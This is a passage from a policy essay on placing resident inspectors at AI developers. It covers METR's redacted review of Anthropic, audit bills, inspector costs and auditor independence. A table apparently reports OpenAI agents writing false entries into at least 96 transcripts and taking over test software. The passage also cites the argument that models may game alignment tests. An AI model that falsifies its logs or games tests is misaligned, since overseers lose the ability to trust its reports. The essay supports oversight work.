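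Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR's agreement did allow it to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

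The assessment still gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. Anthropic was less certain in a private version, which METR could read. Its central estimate there was just below twofold, but it considered a higher figure plausible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators.

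The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. It did not credit METR's review, so the timing may be a coincidence.

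This is good evidence that evaluators with inside access can correct a company's public account, but weaker evidence about monitoring, because METR was studying the pace of research. Nobody has yet shown that evaluators working inside a developer would catch an incident the company had missed or mishandled.

### Legal powers and proposals

The European Commission has the only legal power of this kind already in force. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the market, The Next Web reported that month. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows an evaluation when a developer's documents are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or when the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

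This is more like a special investigation than standing inspection, because the Commission needs a reason to begin and the evaluators are not permanently based at the company. The Commission may soon have a reason, because the AI Office has already judged the first documents it received from OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient.

The SAFE AI Act is the closest American proposal to a resident inspector. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November. The bill would also require incident reports and give the government emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy,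 Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

Other bills rely on private auditors. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, would require audits of the largest developers every six months, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Each developer would have to retain an auditor licensed by the Commerce Department, which could revoke the licence of any auditor that lost its independence. The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office adds that auditors would be immune from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited. Immunity would make the work easier to take on but remove one reason to be careful. The draft met opposition at once, partly because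 it would have overridden, for three years, state laws on developing AI models.

In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned the audit provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and changed the audit schedule. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026), large developers would undergo a compliance audit once a year. The largest, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years, would also have to retain a licensed organisation for continuing assessment. Its staff could see unredacted records at any time. If they judged that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

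California is also trying to make audits mandatory, partly through the proposed Assure Act. In October, the state's lawmakers were still learning what AI evaluators do and where the work can go wrong, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

| Law or proposal | Who would check | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
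| EU AI Act | The Commission, or experts it appoints | In force |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Outline; sponsors still drafting the text |
| Great American AI Act | Licensed private auditors, every six months | Draft; audit provisions moved to the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private auditors, yearly, with continuing assessment of the largest developers | Before Congress; not law |
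| Assure Act (California) | Auditors | Proposed |

### What an inspector would do all day

An inspector at an AI developer could follow much the same daily routine as a resident inspector at a nuclear plant, and could use the events before the Hugging Face breach to decide where to look.

| What to examine | What to check | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of agents' actions | Whether the logs are complete, and whether agents can alter them | At least 96 transcripts contained false entries |
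| Alert queue | Who closed each alert, how quickly, and on what grounds | Staff let a hacking test continue after an alert |
| Unresolved incidents | Whether engineers found the cause or only repaired the symptom | Staff rebuilt the software that agents had taken over, then restarted the tests |
| Changes to safeguards | Who approved switching one off, and what replaced it | The company turned off some safeguards to measure what its models could do |
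| Staff concerns | Whether managers heard them and responded | Incident leaders did not know what another team had seen in May |

No inspector could read every alert, but small samples reviewed frequently are still likely to reveal mistakes. Suppose staff wrongly dismiss one alert in a hundred. An auditor who visits once a year and reviews 20 closed alerts has an 82% chance of seeing no mistakes (0.99^20 ≈ 0.82). A resident inspector who reviews 20 every week will have read 1,040 by the end of the year, and would expect about ten of them to have been wrongly dismissed.

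This assumes that the inspector can recognise a wrongly dismissed alert. At Davis-Besse, the resident inspectors saw the rust but did not know what it meant. An inspector at OpenAI in late June might have read the alert about the hacking test, heard that the on-call staff saw no need to stop, and agreed with them. The inspector would have been more useful with the authority to ask for a written reason for not stopping, and with a specialist to call.

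### What resident inspectors would cost

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers. If each had two resident inspectors, and each inspector cost what the NRC charges nuclear plants for one ($337 an hour for 1,481 hours a year), the total would be about $5 million a year.

That is probably too low, since two people could not keep up with a large AI developer. METR's assessment gives a better idea of the work involved. Two and a half people working 40 hours a week for eleven weeks spent about 1,100 hours on one main question. That is nearly as many hours as the NRC now plans to spend each year on baseline inspection of a whole nuclear site. If each developer had two residents and a visiting team carried out ten inquiries of that size a year, the total would be about 14,000 hours per developer. The table doubles the hourly rate for this case because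 AI specialists are expensive.

| Arrangement | Inspectors needed | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Two residents at each of 5 developers | 10 | $5 million |
| The same, plus ten large inquiries at each, at double the hourly rate | 47 | $47 million |
| Two residents at each of 5,000 deployers | 10,000 | $5 billion |
| One 40-hour visit a year to each of 5,000 deployers | 135 | $67 million |

The second row is less than half of the $100 million a year that the Great American AI Act draft would authorise for the Commerce Department's AI centre. The draft would also let the centre charge developers fees, as the NRC charges nuclear plants. These figures exclude the companies' staff time, the computing that inspectors would use, and the cost of protecting what inspectors learn.

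Placing resident inspectors at 5,000 deployers, the organisations that use AI models in their products or work, would cost $5 billion a year. That number of deployers is only illustrative, and the true number is surely far higher. Annual visits would be affordable, but a team that comes for one week a year is conducting an audit, and it would miss most changes between visits.

Expertise is a problem as well as money. An inspector who understands one developer's systems can use that knowledge every day, but an inspector of deployers would move between hospitals, banks and recruitment agencies and need to know what a bad outcome looks like in each. Regulators that already oversee hospitals and banks could do this better, using incident reports to decide where to inspect. The June draft in Congress likewise focused on developers and left most deployers outside its direct scope, according to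 PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026).

### How far an AI developer resembles a reactor

A resident inspector at a nuclear plant can walk to a leaking pump. But an AI developer's models run in data centres that may be far from its offices, and the evidence is in its software. Access to the developer's systems is therefore more useful to an inspector than being in its offices, and an inspector with that access may not need to be there every day.

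The NRC also knows fairly well what can go wrong with a reactor, and it has numerical limits to inspect against. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI has nothing comparable. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and a model that does well on alignment tests may just have learned to game them. Companies also seldom make standardised claims that an auditor could show to be true or false. Cotra worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature.

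The objection is persuasive for judgements about overall risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, auditors would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, and nobody knows how to measure either the benefits or the risk. But much of an inspector's work would be simpler, such as checking whether OpenAI's staff follow the company's new 30-minute rule for pausing work after an alert. Such checks would not establish whether the company's plan is adequate.

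Settled standards don't guarantee safety either. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant stayed within the NRC's limit on leakage while acid corroded the reactor's lid. Inspections could also help to produce standards for AI, if enough of the evidence becomes public for other researchers to debate it. Public access to that evidence is Cotra's main concern, and it makes Anthropic's redactions more harmful than they might seem.

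AI developers also change much faster than reactors. METR's review of the risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July appeared 113 days later, after Anthropic had published a safety report on a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. A yearly audit would often describe models that the company had replaced. This speed makes AI harder to inspect, but it also strengthens the case for resident inspectors, who can see changes as they happen.

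Having few developers keeps the cost down but makes comparison difficult. The NRC can compare one plant's unplanned shutdowns with those at dozens of others. With five developers, each using different tools and definitions, an inspector who finds 40 unresolved alerts at one of them has little idea whether that is a lot.

### Expertise, trade secrets and security

Governments struggle to hire people who could earn far more at an AI company. The Great American AI Act draft would let the Commerce Department pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. The Institute for Security and Technology says too few staff could make a proposed federal pre-release test meaningless, because developers could go ahead with a release if the testers missed a deadline. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says access is not enough without expertise and repeatable tests, EconoTimes reports.

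Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to limit what inspectors publish, but not what they see. Under the FRONTIER Act, auditors would read unredacted records and the public would get a redacted report. Officials could also receive the full version, so that someone other than the company and its auditor could judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. For this reason, Mowshowitz wants Congress to demand the complete METR assessment.

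Inspectors who know several companies' secrets would be attractive targets for hackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May, trying and failing to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive and has since spent more on security. Inspectors can reduce the risk by reading records only on the company's own equipment, as METR's team at Anthropic could do, but they would then depend on the company to keep those records available.

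### Whom the inspectors depend on

Government inspectors may come under political pressure. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that a White House office had asked officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a division of the Commerce Department, to report to it informally. The White House also prefers to let the industry police itself. An inspector who finds a serious problem at a favoured company might hesitate to pursue it. Fixed terms for the agency's leaders and a duty to send serious findings to Congress would help, though neither would protect the agency's budget.

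Private evaluators avoid that pressure but depend on the companies in other ways. Some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the industry, according to Curi. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, and an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. METR replies that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the field has always been small and people who have worked at a developer are well suited to evaluating its models. Both sides have a point, but a strict ban on such ties would exclude many of the people able to recognise a problem.

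METR's record offers some reassurance that an evaluator can criticise a developer without losing access. Besides its finding on the early-warning threshold, METR (2026) had concluded in May that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, and Anthropic still invited METR back. But a company less interested in appearing open could choose another evaluator.

Developers paying their own evaluators makes this problem worse. In October Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would allow such payment as long as it did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). A developer could still hire a more lenient evaluator the following year. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and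 thinks it reflects Anthropic's business interests.

The FRONTIER Act would have government auditors report every year on whether private auditors remain independent of the industry. A more direct way to protect their independence would be for the regulator to assign each auditor and collect the fee, so that companies could not choose or dismiss their own auditors. The government could also do the audits itself, since there are only about five companies to cover. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks this could be faster and more independent than building a private auditing industry.
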